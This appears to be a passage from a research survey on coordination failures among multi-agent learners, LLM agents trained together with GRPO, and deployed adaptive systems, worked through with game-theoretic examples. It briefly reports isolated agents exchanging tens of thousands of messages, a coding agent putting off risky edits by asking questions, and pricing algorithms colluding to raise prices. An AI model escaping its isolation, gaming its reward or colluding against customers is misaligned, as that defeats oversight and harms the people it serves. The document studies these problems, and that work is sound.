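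The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more favourable account of mixed pairs. It describes a benchmark by Agashe and colleagues in which language models matched or beat specially trained agents at Overcooked, a cooking game for two. The language models also played as well with unfamiliar partners, while the trained agents did much worse. In Hanabi, though, most of the language models barely scored. The kitchen in Overcooked gives both players plenty of cues about what to do next, but a hint in Hanabi is useful only if the partner interprets it as intended.

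The climbing game is a counterexample to the survey's further claim that any failure to cooperate in a purely cooperative game shows a genuine lack of coordination ability. If an agent's partner plays action a less than 61 per cent of the time, the agent may do best by playing action c, however able it is.

### What messages can change

Most of the agents in the learning experiments described earlier could not talk to each other. Talking would make the climbing game much easier, even with hidden payoffs and different labels for each agent. If round 14 gave a reward of 11, one agent could suggest that both repeat what they did in that round, and neither would need to know what the other had played. Because both receive the same reward, neither has a reason to mislead the other.

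Messages are less dependable when interests differ. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), communication consistently improved coordination in the prisoner's dilemma but tended to reduce it in the Battle of the Sexes. A player who announces "I am going to my favourite place" gives the partner useful information, but if both players announce it, they do not meet. The difference between the games needs confirmation, because the Battle of the Sexes had fewer runs to save computing costs and results varied considerably between models and languages.

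A message also has to be true to be useful. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), agents in a stag hunt choose one after another and can read public reports of earlier choices. Some of the reports are corrupted. The paper compares the agents' behaviour with a simple rule that hunts stag whenever the estimated level of cooperation is high enough. It cautions that a match would not prove that the agents hold such an estimate. Accurate reports would help in the climbing game for the same reason that acting in sequence does, but a false report could lead an agent to play a when the other plays b.

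### A test of the missing case

The following design would test language models under the conditions of the original experiments. It is a proposal, and the figures are calculations.

Two agents play the climbing game for 200 rounds, and each sees only its own actions and rewards. To make the game harder to recognise, the experimenter doubles every reward and adds 70, so 11, 7, 6, 5, 0 and −30 become 92, 84, 82, 80, 70 and 10. This changes neither the equilibria nor the order of the actions' average rewards.

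The actions have nonsense words as names, shuffled separately for each agent in each run. Without the shuffling, two identical copies might both try the actions in the order listed. They would then play (a, a), (b, b) and (c, c) in the first three rounds and choose a without ever experiencing a mismatch.

In half of the runs, the experimenter picks both agents' actions at random for the first 30 rounds. This separates poor exploration from poor use of experience. By then the agents have a 97 per cent chance of having played (a, a) at least once. If they have, an agent that averages its rewards for each action will usually make c its first free choice, while one that goes by the best reward will choose a.

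The prompt has three versions. The first describes only three options with unknown rewards. The second adds that another agent's choice also affects the reward. The third adds that both agents receive the same reward and that this reward is fixed for each pair of actions. If a model with an identical record of rewards chooses c under the first version and a under the third, knowing about the partner changed its decision.

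Other runs test whether results change when the two agents are different models rather than copies of the same one, and when agents can send one short message per round. Agents see the history either as a raw list or as the average reward for each action, which tests whether the summary that helped GPT-4 in bandits does harm here.

The baselines play the same games as the language-model agents, for the same number of rounds. They should include a plain Q-learner, an optimistic learner, and the early-committing agent described above, which succeeds a third of the time. Comparison with an agent that knows the payoffs and gives the best reply to its partner's recent actions would show whether a cautious choice was justified. The earlier Q-learning results are not a fair comparison because those agents usually had thousands of rounds.

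Two further games help to identify why agents fail. In Wei and Luke's game without penalties, averaging still favours the wrong action, so agents that fail there cannot be doing so to avoid large losses. Averaging favours the right action in the earlier game that gives a reward of 100 for (a, a), so it does not explain failure in that game.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Agents choose c after the random rounds, but learn a when a partner always plays a | Relative overgeneralisation |
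| Agents choose a after the random rounds, but seldom find it without them | Too little exploration |
| Agents choose a only when the prompt describes the partner | Reasoning about the partner prevents the failure |
| Pairs succeed only if they are copies with the same labels | Shared habits, not learning |
| Pairs find 11 but return to it only if they can send messages | They lack a way to agree on what to repeat |

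With 100 runs of each set-up, the success rate would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points, compared with 22 points for 20 runs. A full set-up needs up to 40,000 model calls, nearly as many as Krishnamurthy and colleagues made to GPT-4 in their whole study. A smaller first step is to generate the 30 random rounds by computer, show each agent its record and ask for a single choice. That takes two calls per run, or 200 for each set-up, and would show whether a model prefers the action with the best average reward or the one with the best single reward.

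## Language models trained together by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes a language model's weights, so when two models train together, each is part of the other's changing environment, as with two Q-learners. If training ranks a model's outputs by how well they do on average with the other model's outputs, averaging could mislead the models as it can mislead Q-learners.

The agents may be separate models, or several roles of one model with a different prompt for each. In *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems* (2025), for example, a rewriter turns a question into search queries, a reranker selects useful results, and an answerer writes the reply. If all three are rewarded for the quality of the reply, a new style of query may improve the reply only once the reranker selects the results that the query retrieves. Action a in the climbing game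 has the same problem, since it earns a reward only if both agents choose it.

### How group-relative scoring treats a risky output

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of runs of the same task from the current model and gives run i the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / s,

where Rᵢ is the run's reward, R̄ the group's mean reward and s its standard deviation. Training makes outputs from runs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs from runs with a negative one less likely.

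The simplest scheme for several agents gives them all the same advantage. The recipe in *DecArena* (2026) samples eight complete team runs per task and applies each run's advantage to every decision in it. MAGRPO, the method of Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also gives every agent the same advantage but does not divide by s.

Suppose two models play the climbing game, start by choosing at random, and produce a group of nine runs that contains each joint action once. The mean reward is −3.44. Subtracting it from each reward gives these advantages. (The climbing-game calculations in this section do not come from the papers.)

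| Model 1's action | With model 2's a | With b | With c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 14.44 | −26.56 | 3.44 | −2.89 |
| b | −26.56 | 10.44 | 9.44 | −2.22 |
| c | 3.44 | 3.44 | 8.44 | 5.11 |

The run in which both models choose a has the highest advantage and pushes both towards a. But the run in which model 1 chooses a and model 2 chooses b has a negative advantage that is larger in size, so training makes model 1 less likely to choose a and more likely to choose c. Model 2's average advantages for a, b and c are −2.89, −4.22 and 7.11, so it also moves towards c. Subtracting the same mean from every reward doesn't change the order of the actions, so their ranking is the same as a plain Q-learner's.

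Dividing by the standard deviation can change that order in small groups. In a group of two with unequal rewards, the higher reward becomes 1 and the lower becomes −1, so a reward of −30 counts no more than any other lower reward. Under random play, a then averages only −0.04 for either model. The action with the highest average is now b for model 1 and c for model 2, so a is still not the best action for either. In larger groups, the result approaches the plain averages.

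Training can favour a safe output over a risky one even when failed coordination carries no penalty. Suppose a model that writes a program's main function passes the tests 40 per cent of the time if it works alone. If it relies on a helper function from its teammate, it passes 90 per cent of the time when the helper fits and never when it doesn't. Training then favours using the helper only if it fits more than about 44 per cent of the time. In general, if a risky output earns an average reward of H when the teammate's output matches and L when it doesn't, and a safe output averages S regardless of the teammate's output, training favours the risky output only if the match rate exceeds (S − L)/(H − L).

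If the safe alternative never succeeds, even rare matches push training in the right direction, but they may be too rare to learn from. At a match rate of 1 per cent, 92 per cent of groups of eight runs contain no success. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) notes that such groups contribute nothing to the update, and that at low success rates the update depends on one or two lucky runs.

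### Resampled, fixed and alternating teammates

The calculation above assumes that each run draws a new output from both models. OpenMLRL lets users set MAGRPO to pair the models' outputs in order (first with first, second with second, and so on) or to pair every output from one model with every output from the other. With four outputs from each of two models, the first method gives four pairs and the second gives 16. Using all combinations reduces the influence of lucky pairings, but it also brings each output's score closer to the average that causes relative overgeneralisation.

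Another option is to keep the teammate's output the same throughout a group. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) argues that a comparison is fair only if all candidates answer the same prompt, which in a team includes what the other agents have written. Its method therefore samples several replies to the same history at each turn and compares them. A model that sees its teammate play *a* can then learn to reply with *a*. But *a* remains a poor choice for the model that moves first until the second model has learned this, and the first model may stop playing *a* before then.

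Holding the teammate's output fixed within each group makes no difference on average if the model cannot see that output. For model 1, playing a has an advantage of 17.33 in groups where model 2 plays a, −22.33 where model 2 plays b and −3.67 where it plays c. The average is again −2.89.

Training the models in turns, with one model's weights frozen while the other learns, does not solve the problem either. With a random teammate, model 1 learns c, and the pair then reaches (b, b) by the same steps as Claus and Boutilier's learners. If the frozen teammate already plays a most of the time, the other model learns a.

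Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, analyse a similar choice. An agent can act independently for an immediate reward R_ind, or collaborate for a smaller one, R_col, in the hope that enough joint effort will later bring a larger reward, R_syn. With a fixed partner that collaborates with probability π, collaborating is best in their two-turn version if

(R_syn − R_ind) π ≥ R_ind − R_col.

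With rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.3 for R_syn, R_ind and R_col, the partner must collaborate at least 75 per cent of the time for collaboration to be worthwhile. In longer games with their own reward values, Park and colleagues found that an agent trained against a partner that collaborated 50 to 70 per cent of the time tended to avoid collaboration. They also calculated an equilibrium for two adapting agents, working backwards from the last turn, and found much more collaboration. They did not simulate two learners, so the result does not show that learners would reach that equilibrium.

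The formula describes a stag hunt, in which mutual collaboration is risk-dominant only if R_syn exceeds 3R_ind − 2R_col, or 1.2 in the example. Park and colleagues' condition for two adapting agents, as printed, requires only that R_syn exceed 2R_ind − R_col, or 0.9. This is enough to make mutual collaboration an equilibrium, but not to make it risk-dominant, so two agents that start at random could satisfy the condition and still learn to act independently. The condition may be a misprint, because one term in it looks like the risk-dominance condition with two symbols exchanged.

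### What trained teams have gained

Park and colleagues trained small language models (about 3 to 8 billion parameters) to debate maths and language problems. Another model scores each answer, and the reward for each debating model, or agent, combines the score of its current answer with the scores of all agents' later answers. On a maths test, three agents trained on the language task improved their score from 67.7 to 72.0 per cent over three rounds of debate, while untrained agents fell from 67.7 to 64.0 per cent. The agents in the main experiments did no better than the original model when answering alone, so the gain seems to come from how they used one another's answers.

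Liu and colleagues trained two models to write a program together without communicating. One writes a helper function and the other writes the main function. The reward depends on structure, syntax and test results, with a bonus if the main function properly uses the helper. The table shows the average percentage of tests passed on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and on CoopHumanEval, a set chosen to suit teamwork.

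| Set-up | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One 7-billion-parameter model, untrained | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| The same model, trained alone | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two 3-billion-parameter models, untrained | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| The same two models, trained together for one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| The same two models, trained together over several turns with error reports | 68.4 | 75.0 |

Training made the pair much better, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of training the models together, because it includes no pair whose members learned their roles separately.

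GRPO can also become unstable with several agents. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that normalising each agent's advantages separately restores convergence. Separate normalisation prevents large variation in one agent's results from distorting another's updates. It does not change how an agent's own outputs rank, so it would not prevent relative overgeneralisation.

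*SRPO* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives one shared advantage to the outputs that jointly produce the next step, such as several search queries sent at once. It also limits the combined change in these outputs' probabilities. With models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, its search teams averaged 40.1 and 45.6 per cent, compared with 32.5 and 42.1 for single agents trained by GRPO. SRPO beat the strongest multi-agent baseline by 3.2 and 1.8 points on search but only 0.2 on maths. The baseline figures came from other papers, not new runs, so small differences mean little. The models still sample their outputs separately, and an output's average advantage still depends on the other outputs usually produced with it.

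### When one agent does all the work

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that training can leave one agent with almost nothing to do. They studied ReMA, in which one model alternates between two roles to solve maths problems. A meta-thinking agent plans and checks the work, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. Every turn in a run receives the same advantage.

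To measure an agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to that agent's output and recorded how much the probabilities of the next output changed. The reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero during training, and it often left its turns blank or copied the meta-thinking agent. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ReMA averaged 52.0 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with 50.2 for the untrained pair and 55.1 for a single agent trained by GRPO.

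Zhang and colleagues trace this "lazy agent" problem to a term that divides each run's update by its number of turns. If a two-turn run and a four-turn run both succeed, each turn of the shorter run gets twice the weight. Runs with a lazy agent had fewer turns early in training, so the extra weight could reinforce laziness. But this explanation is incomplete. When both runs fail, the same term discourages the shorter run more strongly, although Zhang and colleagues write that it does so less strongly. If short and long runs succeed equally often, these effects cancel on average.

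Their experiments are better evidence that the term matters. Their method removes the term, rewards steps that influence what follows, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. It averaged 58.4 per cent with the same model. On one benchmark, OlympiadBench, putting the term back lowered the score from 52.3 to 47.9 per cent, and removing the reward for influence lowered it to 45.3 per cent.

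This collapse is a failure of credit assignment. Training does not distinguish which agent's output earned the reward, so a lazy agent receives full credit for a success to which it contributed nothing. In relative overgeneralisation, each agent's action affects the reward, and its estimate of the action's average reward is accurate for the partners it has met. Fixing the partner at its best behaviour should therefore lead an overgeneralising agent to the better action, but a lazy agent could keep copying a competent partner. The two problems may still occur together. A meta-thinking agent that solves the whole problem itself does fairly well with almost any reasoning agent, so averaging over partners could also favour this behaviour.

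### Whether pretraining avoids the problem

No published study appears to test whether language models trained together suffer from relative overgeneralisation. Lin and colleagues used the climbing game, but their model wrote programs while its weights stayed fixed. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) describes a small matching game, without language models, in which ordinary policy gradients get stuck at a point where both agents always move to 0, although matching on 1 would be better.

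Liu and colleagues' coding pairs may be an example. When they had little training data suited to cooperation, the model that wrote the main function was usually conservative, adding a fallback in case the helper failed or merely building on the helper's result. Dividing the problem between the two functions could be more efficient but caused more errors. Relative overgeneralisation would favour a fallback because it works with many different helpers, but a fallback may also be the right choice if helpers remain unreliable. Retraining the main model with a fixed, reliable helper would show whether it can learn the more efficient division. Running that pair with ordinary helper errors would then show whether the division is worthwhile.

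High accuracy would not rule out coordination failure. In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, Jang and Kim (2026) studied teams whose roles and connections adapt to a task while the model's weights stay fixed. Some teams answered accurately even though their agents ignored their roles or one another's messages, because the individual models were strong enough to solve the problems on their own.

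Pretrained language models will probably have less trouble than Q-learners, because they do not start by acting at random and may already produce outputs that fit together. If both models in the climbing game start by choosing a 70 per cent of the time and each of the other two actions 15 per cent of the time, a has the highest average reward for each of them, and training makes them choose it more often.

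A model can be good at a task without being good at working with a partner. Park and colleagues' untrained agents gained nothing from a third round of debate, and Liu and colleagues' untrained coding pairs scored only about 23 per cent on cooperation. Pretraining can also make both models cautious at the start of reinforcement learning. If each independently tries a risky output in 1 per cent of runs, both try it in only one run in 10,000. About 99 of every 100 attempts by either model then fail because the other doesn't match it, and training discourages the output if the total penalty for those failures exceeds the reward for the rare success.

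A designer could check for relative overgeneralisation before training by sampling outputs from both models and scoring every combination. If the best combination consists of outputs that score poorly on average, training by group averages is likely to move the models away from it.

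## What the results predict for populations of deployed adaptive systems

AI systems that different companies own are beginning to deal with one another and to adapt as they do so. The results from small games suggest an argument about where such populations will end up:

1. Deployed systems adapt to the outcomes they get while other systems are adapting too.
2. Each system treats the others as part of its environment.
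3. A system that adopts the best joint practice alone earns less than it would from a cautious practice.
4. The other systems vary enough for averaging to favour the cautious practice.

If all four premises hold, populations of deployed adaptive systems should settle on practices that are safe but worse for every system, and stay there. Nobody appears to have tested the whole argument on deployed systems, though there is evidence on each premise.

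### Fast and slow handovers

Suppose many delivery firms each use an agent to arrange parcel handovers with other firms. Under the fast protocol, two vehicles meet and exchange parcels directly. Under the slow fallback, each vehicle uses a depot. If only one agent uses the fast protocol, its vehicle waits for a partner that never comes. The table gives the reward to the agent in the row. (The example and all calculations based on it do not come from the literature.)

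| | Other agent uses fast | Other agent uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent uses fast** | 10 | −5 |
| **Agent uses slow** | 4 | 4 |

If a share x of the other agents use the fast protocol, it earns an average of

10x − 5(1 − x) = 15x − 5.

Suppose that deployed agents interact in randomly matched pairs and each chooses between a fast and a slow protocol. An agent using the fast protocol earns 10 if its partner also uses it and loses 5 otherwise, while the slow protocol always earns 4. The fast protocol has the higher average reward only if more than 60 per cent of agents use it. When half of them do, it averages 2.5, so agents that begin at random and average their rewards will move to the slow one. Once all of them have done so, they earn 4 each instead of 10, and an agent that switches back alone does worse. The game is a stag hunt in which the slow protocol is risk-dominant.

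A small population can settle on the fast protocol by chance, but a large one hardly ever will. Suppose each agent chooses its first protocol by tossing a coin, then all agents switch at once to whichever protocol would have earned them more against the others' choices. Ten agents end on the fast protocol if at least seven start on it, which happens 17 per cent of the time. With 100 agents, the chance of ending on the fast protocol is 1.8 per cent, and with 1,000 it is about one in ten billion.

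These figures are for a population in which every agent deals equally often with every other. In practice, an agent's payoff from the fast protocol depends on the share of its own handovers that involve adopters. Suppose ten firms make 65 per cent of their handovers with one another. None of them would gain by switching first, but if all ten switch together, the fast protocol earns them 4.75 on average, even if nobody else adopts it.

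### How deployed systems adapt

The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) separates systems that change a model's weights from systems that leave the weights fixed and change an external memory. The weights can change continually through online learning, or every few months when a developer retrains the model and releases a new version.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses online learning. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of the model and collect the data for the next update. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports updates to the company's coding agent as often as every five hours.

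The suggestion model is trained to maximise its average reward, as the argument requires. In a simplified version of that reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. Suggesting is worthwhile only if the programmer accepts more than 25 per cent of the time, as the fast protocol is worthwhile only above 60 per cent. After training, the model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. The developers wanted this reduction because unwanted suggestions distract programmers.

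Most language-model agents adapt through their prompts and memories rather than weight updates. *CLaaS* (2026), which proposes continual weight updates, describes current adaptation as mainly in-context learning. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that agents with fixed weights can learn from the feedback their ordinary work produces. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), such agents may remain in use for weeks or months, and teams of them can store shared patterns of collaboration.

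What an agent stores could change the prediction. *RIZZ* (2026) describes a memory for models whose weights the user cannot update. An automatic check scores each result, and the system stores only interactions that score well enough, while demoting or discarding weak ones. If a delivery agent treated handovers this way, it would remember the rewards of 10 and forget the losses of 5. It would then favour the fast protocol, much as an optimistic learner does, and face the same risk from partners that never switch. However, RIZZ scores a model's answers, so the effect on its dealings with other adaptive agents is a guess.

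Periodic retraining slows adaptation but does not make it less cautious. If half of the other agents used the fast protocol during the months covered by the training records, a new version trained on average rewards would choose the slow one. Other firms' new versions would then learn from records in which fewer agents use the fast protocol.

There is good evidence that deployed systems adapt, but much less that they adapt to one another. Cursor's models, for example, learn mainly from programmers, who may change their habits but are not reinforcement learners choosing a shared protocol.

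### Whether systems see only their own rewards

A delivery agent would normally know which firm it was dealing with. If it kept a separate record for each partner, it would need only one partner that used the fast protocol more than 60 per cent of the time, rather than 60 per cent of the population. The two could continue with the protocol while everyone else used depots. The population's coordination problem would become many separate problems between pairs, which are easier to solve by luck or persistence.

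Agents may also exchange information that their developers did not expect them to have. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning. They define miscoordination as any shortfall from the best outcome among agents with the same objective, so relative overgeneralisation would count. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which may get worse as systems become more capable, because in those cases the agents' own objectives are at odds with the desired outcome.

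Messages would help the delivery agents much as they would help a pair in the climbing game. Although the delivery agents have separate rewards, they would gain nothing from a false announcement, because an agent on the slow protocol earns 4 whatever its partner does. Hammond and colleagues note that agents may still have no time to talk, may not recognise that a situation requires coordination, or may connect the same words to different actions. For example, a delivery agent's offer of a "direct handover" does not help if its partner takes this to mean a handover at the depot door.

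### What a lone adopter loses

The penalty for adopting the fast protocol alone depends partly on how engineers design it. Suppose an agent first asks whether its partner supports the protocol, at a cost of 0.5, and uses the depot if the answer is no. It earns 9.5 with an adopter and 3.5 with anyone else. Asking first is then better than always using the depot once

9.5x + 3.5(1 − x) > 4,

or when more than 8.3 per cent of the other agents support the protocol. One cheap question has lowered the threshold from 60 per cent to about 8.

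Firms could also share the losses from failed handovers. If the two agents in a mismatch split their combined reward of −1 equally, the fast protocol becomes the better choice once more than 30 per cent of agents use it. Agents that started by choosing protocols at random would then move towards it.

Neither remedy works when a mismatch causes harm before anyone can ask about it. Hammond and colleagues tested such a mismatch in simulated traffic. They trained one version of GPT-3.5 to yield to emergency vehicles by moving right, following US rules, and another to move left, following Indian rules. A separate vision model described each scene to them. The trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for base models without this training.

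This is miscoordination only in the narrow sense. The models did not adapt to each other during the test, so the result shows how much harm incompatible habits can do, but not what behaviour learning would produce. Hammond and colleagues list three sources of miscoordination: incompatible strategies, the difficulty of telling which agent caused a result, and too few interactions to learn from. They do not list averaging that draws a group to a worse equilibrium.

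### How much the other systems vary

In the driving test, the base models rarely clashed, and Hammond and colleagues note that systems built from the same base model may find it easier to reason about one another. If most delivery firms used one model and it chose the fast protocol from the start, the share of adopters could begin above 60 per cent, and averaging would then favour that protocol. Training for different countries or customers works against this by making the systems less alike, as it did for the drivers.

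People's decisions to adopt or override an algorithm add further variation. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes laboratory experiments in which participants decide whether to adopt a pricing algorithm, and in some cases can override it. The paper argues that studies which leave out this choice may overestimate the risk of collusion. A delivery agent is a less reliable partner if its owner sometimes overrides it. If every adopter abandoned the fast protocol at random in 45 per cent of handovers, even universal adoption would leave x at 55 per cent, below the threshold, and the slow protocol would be the right choice.

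Variation matters most at the beginning, because once every agent uses the slow protocol, any agent that switches by itself does worse, which is enough to keep them all using it.

### Pricing algorithms as a test

Pricing software provides the best evidence on separately owned learners that adapt to one another, and it does not fit a general prediction of caution. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that used Q-learning to set prices. In the main version, two sellers chose among 15 prices. Each began by valuing a price at what it would earn against a rival who chose uniformly at random, which is the kind of average that misleads learners in the climbing game. The researchers measured the result by

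Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π̄ is the average profit after learning, πᴺ the profit in the competitive equilibrium of a single round, and πᴹ the profit if the sellers acted as a monopoly. Across the learning and exploration rates they tried, Δ ranged from 70 to 90 per cent. The sellers had reached an outcome that was good for them and bad for their customers, without communicating.

These learners observed more than an independent learner in the climbing game does. Each saw both sellers' prices from the previous round and kept a value for each of its 15 possible prices under each of the 225 price combinations, or 3,375 values in total. It could therefore learn to respond to a price cut with low prices for a while and then return to high ones. When Calvano and colleagues removed this memory, the sellers priced almost competitively.

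A seller gains in a single round by undercutting its rival, so memoryless sellers set low prices because their interests conflict, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and not because of relative overgeneralisation. The delivery agents face an easier problem, because the fast protocol is an equilibrium without the threat of punishment. If sellers that remember one round can sustain high prices, delivery agents that remember one round might well reach a shared protocol too.

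They might take a very long time, though. At mid-range settings, the sellers needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour. But prices began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its software in simulation. Much of the delay comes from alter-exploration, which fades slowly. By Calvano and colleagues' formula, a seller still chooses at random 37 per cent of the time after 100,000 rounds. The paper's text gives this figure as 14 per cent, but the formula reaches that level only after about 200,000 rounds.

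Memory of past prices may not always be necessary. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found that even simple Q-learners without it can cooperate most of the time in a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, the process runs as follows:

1. Both agents cooperate, and each values cooperation at about 3.
2. Occasional trials of defection earn 5, so one agent starts to defect. Its partner now earns 0 from cooperation and soon defects too.
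3. Both earn 1, and their estimates for defection fall.
4. They have seldom tried cooperation since, so their estimates for it are still fairly high, and both return to it.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling". The agents explore independently, but their estimates rise and fall together because both depend on the same joint actions. The averages calculated for the climbing game assume that a partner's choice is independent of the agent's own estimates, so they can leave out this effect. Coupling disappears if an algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), it appeared at moderate exploration rates and vanished at high ones. Coupling may also be weaker in a population of hundreds, where no single partner has much influence on an agent's rewards, than between two learners that always meet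 each other.

Evidence from real markets only partly agrees. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set prices. To separate the software's effect from a station's own reasons for adopting it, they used decisions made at the brands' headquarters. An early working paper from the project reports that adoption raised profit margins by 9 per cent, but only where a station had competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28 per cent if both adopted the software but did not change if only one did.

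In the two-station markets, as in the handover example, the gain came only when both sides had adopted. But the average margin did not fall in markets with one adopter, so these markets show no sign of the penalty for acting alone that the argument depends on.

The American Antitrust Institute (2025), an advocacy group, argues from real-market evidence that lower prices from algorithms soon give way to higher ones. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) describes an exception. Its simulated sellers chose prices and advertising bids. When shoppers' search costs were high, the learners settled on lower bids, which reduced their costs and led to prices below the competitive level. Sellers and buyers both gained. Data on about 2 million Amazon products fit this pattern, with lower prices where estimated search costs and algorithm use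 were both high. But Zhao and Berman had to infer algorithm use from how sellers' prices moved together, and such a correlation may have other causes.

In these simulations, the learners escaped outcomes that were worse for them, such as price competition and expensive bidding. Whether this is good for others depends on the market.

### Interventions on a whole population

A single developer can often correct an agent that becomes too cautious. Jackson and colleagues found that Cursor's coding agent had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it did not write. The developers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. But a delivery firm that inspected its own agent would find nothing to correct, because the slow protocol is the best reply to the other agents. A remedy has to involve several firms at once or reduce the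 risk to the firm that switches first.

| Measure | Premise it weakens | Effect in the handover example |
|---|---|---|
| A common default | Partners vary enough to favour caution | Fast pays if over 60 per cent follow it |
| Asking before each handover | A lone adopter loses | Threshold falls to 8 per cent |
| Sharing losses from mismatches | A lone adopter loses | Threshold falls to 30 per cent |
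| Staggered updates | All systems adapt at once | Protects fast once it is established |
| Joint testing before release | Each treats the others as environment | Shows developers the reward of 10 |

A default probably works better if adopting it takes no effort. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), an experiment with human participants, prices rose most when the software recommended a specific cooperative strategy and let sellers adopt it with one click. Advice from a language model alone did not raise prices. Ease of adoption is also a risk, because buyers would not want the strategy that spread in this experiment. Messages and shared conventions can help firms fix prices as well as exchange parcels, which is why Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as a separate kind of failure.

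Staggered updates help agents keep a good practice but not reach one. Suppose all agents use the fast protocol, and each new version falls back on the slow one for its first few days. If half of the firms update in the same week, the fast protocol averages 2.5 and the others have reason to abandon it. If only a tenth update at a time, it still averages 8.5. But if everyone already uses the slow protocol, each firm that updates in turn will find the slow protocol best. To leave it, enough firms must switch on the same date.

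Hammond and colleagues argue that developers generally build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. Joint testing addresses this gap. Testing either driving model among cars that followed its own country's rules would probably have missed the problem. For the delivery firms, a joint test would run several firms' agents together under each protocol and measure the rewards for matches and mismatches. The test should then start all the agents on the fast protocol and let them adapt, to see whether they keep it. However, a good result would not make the agents adopt the fast protocol after release unless the firms also agreed to start them on it.

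### What would refute the prediction

Researchers can test the prediction only where they can measure the rewards and the starting share of adopters. If that share is above the threshold, the argument predicts that the population will reach the better practice. The argument would be wrong if populations regularly reached the better practice after starting below the threshold, even though they met all four premises and had no common default, messages or agreed date for switching.

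One success would not be enough evidence, because when ten delivery agents start by tossing coins, about three or four populations in 20 should reach the fast protocol by luck. Ten or more successes in 20 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 sets of trials, so that result would show that the agents were doing something the threshold calculation leaves out, such as coupling.

A population's use of the slow protocol is not enough to confirm the argument, because the fast one may be unreliable or no better. The firms could test this by all switching to the fast protocol for a trial period while their agents continue to adapt. If the agents then earn higher rewards and keep using it, their earlier caution had kept them on the worse protocol. The caution was justified if they drift back to the slow protocol and their measured rewards were lower under the fast one.
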